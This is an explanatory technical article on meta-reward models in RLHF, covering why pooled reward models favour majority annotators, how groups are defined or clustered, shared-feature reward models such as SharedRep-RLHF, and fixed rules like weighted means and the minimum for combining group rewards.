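# Meta-reward models: combining the preferences of several groups into one reward

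## Why one reward model favours the majority, and what a meta-reward model changes

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. They usually fit a single reward model to everyone's comparisons, and when people disagree, its scores tend to follow the larger group. A meta-reward model is one remedy. Developers fit a separate reward model to each group, then combine the groups' scores into the single score used for training, either by a formula or with another trained model.

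### Training from human feedback in three steps

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard procedure, which begins with supervised fine-tuning. Developers take a pre-trained language model and train it further on good examples of a task, such as dialogue or summaries. The resulting reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, can do the task but has not yet been trained on comparisons.

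Next comes reward modelling. The fine-tuned model produces two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to a prompt $x$, and a person picks the better one. The reward model $r(x,y)$ assigns a number to a response. To connect numbers with choices, developers assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

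Equal rewards mean a coin toss; a gap of 1 means a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Fitting the reward model means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over the collected comparisons, where $y_w$ is the response the person chose and $y_l$ the one they rejected:

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model, now called the policy $\pi$, writes responses, collects rewards for them, and shifts towards what earns more. Its objective is

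$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its strength. The policy that maximises this objective gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

Some preference training does not use a reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes direct methods, descended from direct preference optimisation (DPO), that update the language model on the comparisons themselves. These methods produce no separate scores to combine, so the rest of this discussion concerns the three-step version.

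The people who supply the comparisons shape the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on its InstructGPT models, lists the people who shaped its reward as paid labellers, the researchers who wrote the labellers' instructions, and the customers whose prompts made up the training data. The paper does not claim that these were the right people to ask.

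### Why pooling averages

Suppose several groups supply comparisons, and group $u$ supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of them. For a given prompt and pair of responses, let $p_u$ be the probability that a member of group $u$ prefers $y_1$. A comparison drawn at random from the pile then favours $y_1$ with probability

$$\bar p = \sum_u \eta(u)\, p_u$$

A pooled reward model has no record of who made which comparison, so it has to predict one probability $q$ for the pair. Its expected loss is $-\bar p \log q - (1-\bar p)\log(1-q)$. The derivative with respect to $q$ is $-\bar p/q + (1-\bar p)/(1-q)$, which is zero only at $q = \bar p$. The best prediction is therefore the average of the groups' preferences, weighted by how much data each group supplied. Chakraborty and colleagues prove the same result as a lemma.

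Suppose 80% of the data for a pair comes from people who always prefer $y_1$, and 20% from people who always prefer $y_2$. The pooled model's best prediction is 0.8, which is exactly the probability that a random annotator chooses $y_1$, and corresponds to a reward gap of $\log 4$, or about 1.39, in favour of $y_1$. But the prediction would also be 0.8 if every person preferred $y_1$ four times in five, so the pooled model can't distinguish a divided population from one that shares a mild preference.

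Reinforcement learning then widens the split. If the reference model was equally likely to write either response, the odds of $y_1$ over $y_2$ under the solution above are $4^{1/\beta}$. These odds are 4 to 1 when $\beta = 1$, the same as the division of opinion, but about a million to one when $\beta = 0.1$, so the policy almost never writes the response that a fifth of the people preferred.

The pair-by-pair result has a limit, because a reward model gives each response one score, and a single set of scores cannot always reproduce the average preference on every pair at once. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats the annotator's identity as "hidden context", meaning information that affects the comparisons but never reaches the reward model. It proves that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to unlimited data of this kind, with pairs drawn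 uniformly, ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives.

Borda count can pick a different winner from majority rule. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses a, b, c, and 40% rank them b, c, a. Most people prefer a to b, but b wins the count. It beats a 40% of the time and c every time, for an average of 70%, while a beats each of the others 60% of the time. A minority's favourite can therefore win under pooling if it is the majority's second choice, but not if it is the majority's last choice, because it then loses every pairing.

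Comparisons also don't record how much each choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students with college admissions, whose developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Most of the users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. For example, if the information made the chatbot one unit less useful to 80% of users and ten units more useful to the other 20%, it would raise average usefulness by 1.2 units, but 80% of the comparisons would still favour leaving it out.

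### What pooling costs a minority

More data does not cure this. Chakraborty and colleagues derive a floor under the error that holds even with infinite data. They assume that the reward is linear, $r(x,y) = \langle \phi, \psi(x,y)\rangle$, with a feature vector $\psi$ of length at most $D$. Write $\phi^*$ for the parameters of the pooled reward model and $\phi_u^*$ for those that fit group $u$ alone. Then

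$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u^*\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{4D}$$

The lower bound is higher when the group's share of the data, $\eta(u)$, is smaller and when its preferences are more unusual, as measured by $\epsilon$. This is the total variation distance (a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) between the preferences of $u$ and some other group $j$, minus the largest distance between $j$ and any group except $u$. With only two groups, $\epsilon$ is the distance between them, and the lower bound for a group with 20% of the data is four times as high as for a group with 80%.

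The bound is uninformative for a group in the middle of the range of opinion, because $\epsilon$ must be positive. The proof also uses "minority" to mean the group with the most distant preferences, whatever its size, so the bound applies most naturally to groups that are both small and unusual.

A companion theorem shows how the reward error affects the policy. It gives a lower bound on the alignment gap, which is how much worse a group does, by its own objective, under the policy trained on the pooled reward than under a policy trained for that group alone. The stated bound is again proportional to $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$ and grows as $\beta$ shrinks. The printed proof squares the reward error but mistakenly leaves this numerator unsquared. Correcting the numerator to $\epsilon^2(1-\eta(u))^2$ gives a smaller but still positive lower bound.

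Chakraborty and colleagues also tested a pooled reward model directly, using GPT-4 to simulate two groups of annotators. One group chose responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other chose responses that only a PhD student in the field could follow. The researchers varied the ratio of the two groups and measured how often the pooled model ranked a pair of responses as each group did.

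| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.420 | 0.568 |

Most of the drop in accuracy for the minority has already happened at 2:1, when they make up a third of the users and the model does slightly worse on their comparisons than a coin toss would. The total column is the plain average of the other two, so it gives both groups equal weight. A developer would more likely test on data with the same mix as the training set. At 10:1 that weighting gives about 0.69, as good as the figure for equal groups, so the developer would not see the problem in an ordinary accuracy check.

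Policies trained on the pooled rewards also favour the majority. Chakraborty and colleagues trained such policies and had GPT-4 compare their responses with those of the starting model, Tulu2-7B. As the ratio of majority to minority rose from 1:1 to 10:1, the win rate by the minority's standard fell from 52% to 45%, while the win rate by the majority's standard barely moved, from 56% to 55%. In a smaller experiment with GPT-2, 80% of the comparisons favoured positive film reviews and 20% favoured short ones, and the trained policy wrote reviews that were very positive but not short. Both experiments simulated people with one-line preferences and used models that are now old and small. They show that pooling can favour the majority, but they don't measure how large the effect is among real users.

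Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, found the same gap when they fitted a standard Bradley-Terry reward model to two other benchmarks, which they had adapted to contain rare preferences. On Personal-LLM, where the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support in the population, the model scored 56.67% on minority users and 87.88% on majority users. On DSP, where three minority types each make up 5% of users, it scored 31.47% on minority users, reversing their choice more than two times in three, and 78.76% on majority users. They explain the gap in the same way as the derivation above. The loss sums over the whole dataset, so common preferences contribute more frequent and more consistent updates.

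Results from Zhao and colleagues suggest that rare preferences can be learned from the existing data, rather than being just noisy and hard to learn. When they took a reward model trained on everyone and trained it further on minority data alone, minority accuracy reached 86.67% on Personal-LLM and 82.73% on DSP. Conditioning the reward on information about the user is not enough. Two of the three such methods they tested did worse than the standard model on Personal-LLM's minority.

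### The meta-reward model

If a reward model can learn a minority's preferences when it trains on them separately, the natural move is to keep the groups apart until their scores exist. Let $r_1, \dots, r_G$ be reward models for $G$ groups. A meta-reward model is a function $A$ that turns their scores for a response into one reward:

$$r(x,y) = A\big(r_1(x,y), \dots, r_G(x,y)\big)$$

The rest of the pipeline stays the same. *APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026), for example, replaces the single reward in the KL-penalised objective with the combined reward and trains with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. In its setting, each group keeps its preference data private and sends back only scores. The max-min objective of Chakraborty and colleagues fits the formula less closely, because it takes the minimum over the groups' average rewards under the policy, not over their scores for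 each response.

To see how the substitution helps, suppose that a majority of 80% and a minority of 20% score three responses as below, and that a score of 0.7 means the same to both groups.

| Response | Majority's score | Minority's score | Mean weighted by share | Equal-weight mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| c | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

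A pooled model ranks option a first, because 80% of people prefer it to each of the others. A meta-reward model that weights the groups by size does the same. If it weights the groups equally, or takes the minimum of their rewards, the compromise c wins. So splitting the reward model doesn't by itself help a minority. With pooling, the groups' weights depend on how the data happened to be collected, whereas with a meta-reward model someone has to choose the rule $A$ that combines the groups' rewards.

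Most papers call this reward aggregation. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and Kong, 2024) distinguishes it from preference aggregation, which merges people's stated opinions directly rather than the reward models fitted to them. Names similar to "meta-reward model" mostly refer to other methods. *MetaRM* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts a reward model to the policy's shifting output during training, so that it still distinguishes good responses from bad ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses "MetaRM" for a model that scores critiques written by another reward model where no human critique is available. *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses "Meta Reward Modeling" for a method that learns starting weights over shared reward functions, so that the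 weights adapt quickly to a new user.

### Where a minority can still drop out

Turning people's preferences into a trained policy takes five steps: defining the groups, fitting a reward model to each, putting the scores on a common scale, combining them, and training the policy. A minority's preferences can be lost at any of these steps.

The definition of the groups matters because if a minority has no group of its own, a larger group's reward model averages away its preferences, just as a pooled model would. This can happen whether researchers define groups by demographics or use an algorithm to cluster people by their choices. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) raises a more basic concern, that such methods rely on stable, coherent groups when real preferences are fluid and group membership may be ambiguous.

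A separate reward model for a small group is harder to fit because it learns only from that group's data. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) trained separate reward models for two simulated groups on film reviews, then optimised for the worse-off group. The policy's average score by the minority's standard was 0.673 when the minority made up 20% of the data and 0.590 when it made up 1%. A policy trained on the groups' true rewards scored 0.808. Optimising for the worse-off group could not make up for a poor estimate of what the minority wanted.

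The scale is a problem because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between rewards. Adding 5 to every reward from one group's model doesn't change its predictions, but under the minimum rule that group may never again count as the worst off. Stretching one model's scores relative to another's similarly distorts a mean.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes the usual trade-offs in combining groups' rewards. Taking the mean may mask a particular group's needs, taking the minimum may limit overall performance, and taking the maximum may neglect underrepresented groups.

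The reinforcement learning algorithm can also favour some groups over others. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common choice, has the policy write several responses to a prompt, then subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. (Here "group" means this batch of responses, not a group of people.) *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) analyses a case with pass-or-fail rewards, in which the average strength of an update is proportional to $\sqrt{\rho(1-\rho)}$, where $\rho$ is the share of responses that pass by a given preference group's standard. This factor is 0.5 when half the responses pass and 0.22 when one in twenty does. A group whose standard the policy rarely meets therefore has less than half as much effect on the policy as a group whose standard it meets half the time, even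 when both supply the same amount of data.

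## Dividing people into groups and fitting a reward model to each

Developers must divide people into groups before a meta-reward model can combine the groups' preferences. They can group people by traits such as country or age, or have an algorithm group them by the choices they make. They then fit a reward model to each group, using either that group's comparisons alone or everyone's comparisons together.

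### Groups defined by known labels

The simplest method is to record a group label with every comparison, split the data by label, and fit a reward model to each part by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss. A developer can then place a new person in a group before that person has compared anything, and outsiders can see which groups exist and object to the list.

Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, analyse this case. They call each group a party, meaning a persistent source of preferences. A party can be one person or a stakeholder group whose members all contribute to one dataset. They treat the list of parties as a normative choice made outside the statistical analysis.

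One of their examples shows how much information a group label can carry. Half of a population gives three options A, B and C the rewards 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. In the pooled data, each pair of options splits the population evenly, so a pooled reward model scores all three the same and gives no reason to prefer the compromise, B. With group labels, a separate model for each half recovers that half's ranking, and a rule that protects the worse-off group selects B.

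A demographic label is only a proxy for preferences, though. People of the same age and country disagree about many things, and finer labels quickly reduce the data for each group. Ten countries, four age bands and two genders make 80 groups, so 10,000 comparisons would leave an average of 125 for each. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* describes the same dilemma between sparse data and coarse groups that hide differences among their members. It also notes that information about group membership can be proprietary.

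### Groups learned from people's choices

Developers without useful labels can estimate the groups and the reward models together. Chakraborty and colleagues do this with a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a standard method for fitting a model when some information is missing, in this case which group each person belongs to. The data must record who made each comparison, and the developer has to set the number of groups in advance. The algorithm runs as follows.

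1. Start with one pretrained reward model per group. The models have to differ, or they will all fit everyone equally well.
2. For each person $h$, calculate how probable that person's choices are under each model, and assign the person to the model with the highest value:

$$u(h) = \arg\max_u \prod_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)\,\in\,\mathcal{D}_h} \sigma\big(r_u(x,y_w) - r_u(x,y_l)\big)$$

3. Refit each model by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss on the comparisons of the people assigned to it.
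4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the process converges.

Here $\mathcal{D}_h$ is the set of comparisons made by person $h$. This version uses hard assignment, so each person belongs entirely to one group. Softer versions of EM give each person a probability of belonging to each group.

Suppose one model gives a 70% chance to the first response in each of ten pairs, and the other gives it 30%. If someone chooses the first response in seven of the ten pairs, those choices are $(7/3)^4$, or about 30, times as probable under the first model, so the algorithm assigns that person to the first group. Comparisons for which both models give the same probabilities don't affect the assignment.

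Having more comparisons per person makes the group assignments more accurate. If members of a group choose as their own model predicts 70% of the time, as in this example, the method puts a person in the wrong group 22% of the time with three informative comparisons and 8% of the time with eleven. These figures assume that the two models are already right. Early in training they are not, and wrong assignments mean that each model is next refit partly on data from people who belong in the other group.

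Fitting a model to each person first and then clustering the models is harder still, because each model is fitted to only one person's data. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) compares the two approaches on 30 users with 50 pieces of feedback each. Its method, PREC, pools the feedback within each cluster and refines the assignments and the cluster models together, as the algorithm above does. PREC produced better clusters than methods that started from individual models, and it was more robust as the number of clusters rose.

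Chakraborty and colleagues tested their algorithm on the same kind of GPT-4-simulated users they had used to test their pooled model. They mixed 30 users who wanted elementary-level answers with 30 who wanted PhD-level ones, and fitted two reward models. After the fourth iteration, the algorithm had put every user in the right group. They report similar results for two other pairs of groups, one split between concise and informative answers and the other between friendly and unfriendly ones.

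This was an easy test because the two groups wanted opposite things, everyone within a group followed the same instruction, and the algorithm started with the right number of groups. The groups were also equal in size. Chakraborty and colleagues used unequal groups only to study the pooled reward model, so the clustering test doesn't show whether the algorithm can find a small minority.

The algorithm may not always give a small group its own model, because each step improves the total fit over everyone's choices, and a small group contributes little to that total. Suppose 48% of people want formal answers, 48% want casual ones, and 4% don't care about tone but want short answers where everyone else wants long ones. Half the comparisons test tone and half test length. With two models available, a split by tone makes almost everyone's tone choices predictable and mispredicts only the length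 choices of the 4%. Giving the 4% their own model would leave the tone choices of the other 96% as unpredictable as before. The split by tone therefore fits better, even though it leaves the minority without a model. A third model could solve this, but the developer would need to know to add it. Fit on the training data can't show whether a third model is needed, because it improves with every extra model.

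Real annotators are harder to sort into groups than simulated ones. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) applied a clustering method based on the work of Park and colleagues to 21 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The method learned a list of numbers describing each person's preferences and divided the people into two clusters, and a reward model was then fitted to each cluster. The pooled model correctly predicted 52.1% of choices on the test data, and the cluster models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. The pooled model was barely better than chance, and gains of 1.1 and 0.6 points over it are weak evidence that the clusters were real.

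The similarities between people were also weak evidence. Shashidhar and colleagues represent each person with eight numbers and list three pairs of people with a similarity of 0.75 or more, where 1 means identical direction. Among 21 random lists of eight numbers, about two pairs would reach 0.75 by chance.

### What comparisons can't reveal about disagreement

Clustering depends on knowing which comparisons came from the same person. With one anonymous choice per person, an even split could mean two camps with firm and opposite views, or a population that doesn't care but must choose anyway and does so arbitrarily. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves a general result of this kind and concludes that a better estimator can't solve the problem, because the information was never collected.

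Repeated choices by the same person help distinguish people with opposite preferences from people with none. If two camps exist, someone who prefers the short answer to one question will tend to prefer the short answer to the next, whereas indifferent people will match their earlier choice only half the time. Letting people abstain also helps, since those with no preference can decline to choose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes related work in which Chidambaram and colleagues conclude that choices between two responses may not be enough to tell hidden groups apart, and that richer feedback may be necessary.

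Even a stable cluster may not belong in the combined reward. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* explicitly does not treat every persistent disagreement as a difference in values. Chakraborty and colleagues list gaps in expertise, training and quality control among the reasons annotators disagree. A clustering algorithm would group together annotators who always pick the longer answer to save time, and a rule that protects the worst-off group would then protect them. Someone has to look at each cluster and judge what its members have in common.

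### Why small groups get worse reward models

Suppose the groups are right and each has its own data. A small group still gets a less accurate reward model. Take a linear reward, $r_u(x,y) = \langle \theta_u, \phi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\phi$ is a list of $d$ features computed by a pretrained language model and $\theta_u$ holds the weights that group $u$ places on them. If the group supplies $N_u$ comparisons, a standard bound that Mukherjee and colleagues use gives, leaving out constants and a regularisation term,

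$$\|\hat\theta_u - \theta_u^*\| \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{N_u}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The hat marks the estimate and the star marks the true value. Only the group's own comparisons count, so a group with a hundredth of the data has an error bound ten times as large. The norm here also measures error only in the directions that the group's comparisons cover. If nobody in a small group ever compared a humorous answer with a serious one, the bound gives no assurance about how its model scores humour.

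Park and colleagues describe the choice between pooled and separate models as a trade-off between bias and variance. A pooled model has low variance because it is trained on everyone's data, but it is biased towards the average of the groups. Fitting a separate model to each group removes that bias but increases variance.

A rough calculation shows when a minority benefits from its own reward model. Let $\Delta$ be the distance between the minority's true weights and the majority's, $\eta$ the minority's share of $N$ comparisons, and $d$ the number of features. The squared error of the minority's separate model is about $d/(\eta N)$. If pooling lands on the weighted average of the two sets of weights, the pooled model's squared error for the minority is about $(1-\eta)^2\Delta^2 + d/N$. With 100 features and 10,000 comparisons, a minority that supplies 10% of the data benefits from a separate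 model once $\Delta$ exceeds about 0.33, while one that supplies 1% benefits only once $\Delta$ exceeds about 1. The smaller the group, the further its preferences must be from the majority's before a separate model serves it better.

### Sharing features across groups

There is a middle way between pooling the data and splitting it. Groups can weigh the same considerations differently, so developers can learn the considerations from everyone and only the weights from each group. Park and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues both analyse models of this kind. In the version of Zhong and colleagues, party $m$ has the weights

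$$\theta_m = U\alpha_m$$

where $U$ is a $d \times r$ matrix common to all parties, $\alpha_m$ is a list of $r$ numbers for party $m$, and $r$ is much smaller than $d$. The matrix condenses the $d$ features into $r$ shared ones. Developers fit $U$ and all the $\alpha_m$ at once, by minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over every party's comparisons.

Sharing features reduces the number of parameters to estimate. With 1,000 features and 50 parties, separate models have 50,000 parameters. A joint model with three shared features has 3,000 in $U$ and 150 in the parties' weights. Each party's own data has to determine only three numbers instead of 1,000.

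Zhong and colleagues prove that, for $M$ parties with $n$ comparisons each, the error for every party satisfies

$$\|\hat\theta_m - \theta_m^*\| \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(r^2 + \frac{d\,r^2 \log d}{M} + \log\frac{M}{\delta}\right)}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. The first term, $r^2/n$, is the cost of estimating a party's own weights from its own data. The second has $Mn$ in the denominator, which is the total number of comparisons, and is the cost of estimating the shared features from everyone's data. The last term is the price of a guarantee that covers all parties at once.

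The theorem is of limited help to a small minority. It improves on the separate bound only when $M$ is larger than about $r^2 \log d$, which is about 60 parties for 1,000 features and three shared features. With only a majority and a minority, it offers no improvement. It also requires every party, including the smallest, to have many more comparisons than there are features, because Zhong and colleagues replace $n$ with the size of the smallest party's dataset when parties differ in size. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a party with a few dozen comparisons and a few thousand features.

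Their simulation shows the benefit of the joint method in a setting that suits it. There are 24 parties, 24 features and three truly shared features. The parties fall into three clusters of eight, and half the parties in each cluster supply twice as many comparisons as the others. The researchers compared the joint method with separate models and with two pooled models, one that weighted every comparison equally and one that weighted every party equally. They judged the resulting policies by the geometric mean of the parties' rewards. From 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party, the joint method came closest to the best possible policy. Separate models improved with more data but stayed behind. Both pooled models fell substantially short at every sample size, so weighting the parties equally in the loss did not make up for fitting one reward to all of them.

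The shared features also have to include what the minority cares about. Zhong and colleagues assume that the parties' weights, taken together, vary enough to reveal every shared feature. Suppose 50 groups all judge answers by accuracy and brevity, in different proportions, and one of them also cares about a warm tone. If the developer allows two shared features, the best fit is close to accuracy and brevity, because those explain nearly all the data. The unusual group's model then leaves out tone, which pulls it towards the majority. A third shared feature would make room for tone, but sharing would not improve the estimate of that feature as it does for accuracy and brevity, because only the one group's comparisons contain any information about tone.

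### SharedRep-RLHF

Mukherjee and colleagues designed SharedRep-RLHF for the case where the worst-off group is also small. Their reward model passes a language model's output through a linear layer that all groups share and has a separate output, or head, for each group. The weights of group $u$ are $\theta_u = Bw_u$. The shared layer $B$ has $K$ columns, which they interpret as human traits, and $w_u$ is a list of $K$ non-negative weights that sum to 1. A comparison from one group trains that group's head and the shared layer. The policy then maximises the reward of the worst-off group, as in Chakraborty and colleagues' MaxMin-RLHF, which fits a separate reward model to each group.

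The main theoretical claim for SharedRep-RLHF is that every group's error shrinks with the size of the whole dataset, $N$, instead of the group's own $N_u$. This can't be true in general. If $K$ is at least the number of groups, $B$ can hold each group's weights in a separate column, so the best joint fit is the same as fitting each group separately. A group with a single comparison would then stay badly estimated however much data the other groups supplied. The proof mistakenly treats a sum of the groups' errors, each measured on that group's own comparisons, as one group's error measured on all groups' comparisons. The theorem that SharedRep-RLHF outperforms MaxMin-RLHF and a theorem on how much data the method needs both rely on the same bound.

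The experiments are therefore more informative than the theory. In the first, GPT-2 continued film reviews from the IMDb dataset. The majority preferred short reviews, and the minority's score was 70% positive sentiment and 30% brevity. In the second, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved school mathematics problems from the GSM8K dataset. Correctness made up 20% of both groups' scores. The other 80% was brevity for the majority and detailed, step-by-step explanation in a Socratic style for the minority.

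The table gives each policy's average score and win rate by the minority's standard. The win rates are against a policy trained on the groups' true rewards. That policy scored 0.808 on IMDb and 0.415 on GSM8K.

| Task | Minority share | Score, MaxMin-RLHF | Score, SharedRep-RLHF | Win rate, MaxMin-RLHF | Win rate, SharedRep-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 21.4% | 25.3% |
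| IMDb | 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 25.2% | 26.0% |
| IMDb | 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 28.3% | 31.8% |
| IMDb | 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 24.0% | 31.5% |
| GSM8K | 1% | 0.239 | 0.310 | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| GSM8K | 5% | 0.137 | 0.288 | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| GSM8K | 10% | 0.194 | 0.293 | 11.4% | 28.9% |
| GSM8K | 15% | 0.317 | 0.277 | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| GSM8K | 20% | 0.296 | 0.270 | 31.7% | 22.8% |

On IMDb, sharing helped the minority at every minority size. With a 1% minority, it closed about 44% of the gap between MaxMin-RLHF and the policy trained on true rewards. The majority's average score also rose, from 0.445 to 0.693 in the 1% case, but its win rate fell when the minority was 1%, 5% or 10%.

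On GSM8K, sharing helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less and hurt when it supplied 15% or 20%. This fits the bias-variance tradeoff, since a larger minority has enough data for its own model, and sharing with a majority that wants the opposite style then does more harm than good. But the results are too erratic to locate the crossover confidently. MaxMin-RLHF scored lower with a 5% minority than with a 1% minority, despite having five times as much minority data, and SharedRep-RLHF did slightly worse at 20% than at 1%. The reported margins of error are 0.004 or less, which probably greatly understates the variation between training runs.

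It is also unclear why sharing helped. Both experiments had two groups, with $K=2$ on IMDb and $K=16$ on GSM8K, so the shared layer had room for two unrelated sets of weights and did not force the groups to share anything. The gains may come from the training process, since every majority comparison adjusts a layer that the minority's head also uses, and training may stop before the two heads have fully separated. If so, the benefit would depend on settings such as the learning rate and the number of epochs. The choice of $K$ also mattered somewhat. On IMDb, $K=32$ gave the minority its highest average score, while $K=2$ gave the best win rates for both groups.

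Mukherjee and colleagues gave their simulated groups a shared preference, for brevity on IMDb and for correct answers on GSM8K. Their method is meant to exploit shared preferences, and neither experiment tested groups with nothing in common. The original IMDb experiment by Chakraborty and colleagues was closer to such a test, since its majority cared only about sentiment and its minority only about length.

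A third experiment used TinyLlama, a small chat model, and a dataset of conversations in which the majority weighted harmlessness at 70% and helpfulness at 30%, while the minority valued only helpfulness. Here the majority was the worst-off group. With a 1% minority, SharedRep-RLHF raised the minority's average reward from -0.038 to 0.017 but lowered the majority's from -0.119 to -0.329. Mukherjee and colleagues emphasise that the majority's win rate rose slightly, from 41% to 43%. But the policy was supposed to maximise the worst-off group's average reward, which fell by far more than the minority's rose.

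### What a group reward model assumes

The first assumption all these methods make about the groups is that someone knows how many there are. Developers who use labels set the number by choosing the labels, and those who use clustering supply it as an input.

The groups also don't overlap. Mukherjee et al. and Chakraborty et al. both put each annotator in only one group, so a young person from Kenya can count as young or as Kenyan, but not both. Developers could make a group for each combination of labels, but this would take more data, as described above. They could also count the same person's comparisons in two groups, but then people with several recorded labels would have more influence than people with one.

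The methods also assume that each person belongs to the same group for every prompt, yet someone may want a terse answer about code and a patient one about a medical diagnosis. Hard assignment puts that person in the group that matches most of their comparisons, so a new mix of topics could change their group even if the person hasn't changed. Zhong and colleagues list hidden or overlapping membership and changing preferences as open problems, and their guarantees assume that each party's identity is known and persistent.

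Fitting one reward model to each group assumes that the group's members agree. This assumption matters most for minorities, because a group's model averages its members' preferences just as a pooled model does. Suppose 100 people in each of three countries compare two responses, and in each country 70 prefer $y_1$ and 30 prefer $y_2$. Each country's model learns to predict a 70% preference for $y_1$, and scores it higher by $\log(7/3)$, or about 0.85. Since all three models score $y_1$ higher, combining them by the mean, the minimum or any other rule that follows unanimous groups also favours $y_1$. But 90 people preferred $y_2$, almost as many as took part in any one country. If the developers had grouped people by their choices instead, those 90 would have had their own reward model.

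## Fixed rules for combining group rewards

Once each group has a reward model, the simplest meta-reward model is a fixed formula that combines the groups' scores into one number. The formula determines whose preferences take priority when the groups disagree.

One example shows how the main rules differ. A majority group with 80% of the people and a minority group with the other 20% each score three responses, A, B and C. The example assumes for now that equal scores mean the same to both groups.

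| Response | Majority | Minority | Population-weighted mean | Equal-weight mean | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.16 |

The population-weighted mean ranks A first, and the other three rules rank B first. Those three give the same result only because B does well on each of their criteria, and small changes to the example would make their results differ.

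### The two means

The population-weighted mean multiplies each group's score by its share of the population, $\eta(u)$, and adds up the results:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_u \eta(u)\, r_u(x,y)$$

The case for this rule is utilitarian, since it counts every person equally and so maximises average satisfaction. Its weakness is that a small group rarely changes the outcome. Moving from A to B lowers the satisfaction of each majority member by 0.3 and raises that of each minority member by 0.4, so B scores higher than A only when the minority makes up more than three sevenths (about 43%) of the population.

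This rule still differs from pooling everyone's comparisons, because it takes account of how large each group's reward gap is. Suppose the majority's model scores one response 1 unit above another, and the minority's model scores it 6 units below. A pooled reward model averages the choice probabilities, 73% and 0.2%, and predicts that 59% of choices will favour the majority's response. The weighted mean of the rewards is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, which favours the minority's. Probabilities stop at 0 and 1, so pooling limits how much a strong preference can count. (A large gap in a Bradley-Terry model shows that a group chooses consistently, which need not mean that it cares more.)

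The equal-weight mean gives every group the same weight whatever its size. Zhong and colleagues use it as their utilitarian objective and describe the equal weights as a normative choice. Equal weights protect a small group from being outnumbered, but they make the result depend on how the developer divides people into groups. If the developer splits the majority into four groups with identical preferences, four of the five groups score A at 0.9. The equal-weight mean is then 0.74 again for A and 0.58 for B, so the minority loses its protection although nobody's preferences have changed.

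Neither mean accounts for how evenly a response serves the groups. In the table, the equal-weight mean is 0.50 for both A and C, and it would also be 0.50 for a response that both groups scored at 0.5.

### The minimum

The minimum rule uses the lowest group score as the reward:

$$R(x,y) = \min_u r_u(x,y)$$

Chakraborty and colleagues take the idea from social choice theory, the study of how to turn many people's preferences into one decision. Under the theory's egalitarian rule, a society maximises the welfare of whoever is worst off. Splitting the majority into four identical groups doesn't change the minimum, so a developer can't weaken a minority by changing how everyone else is grouped.

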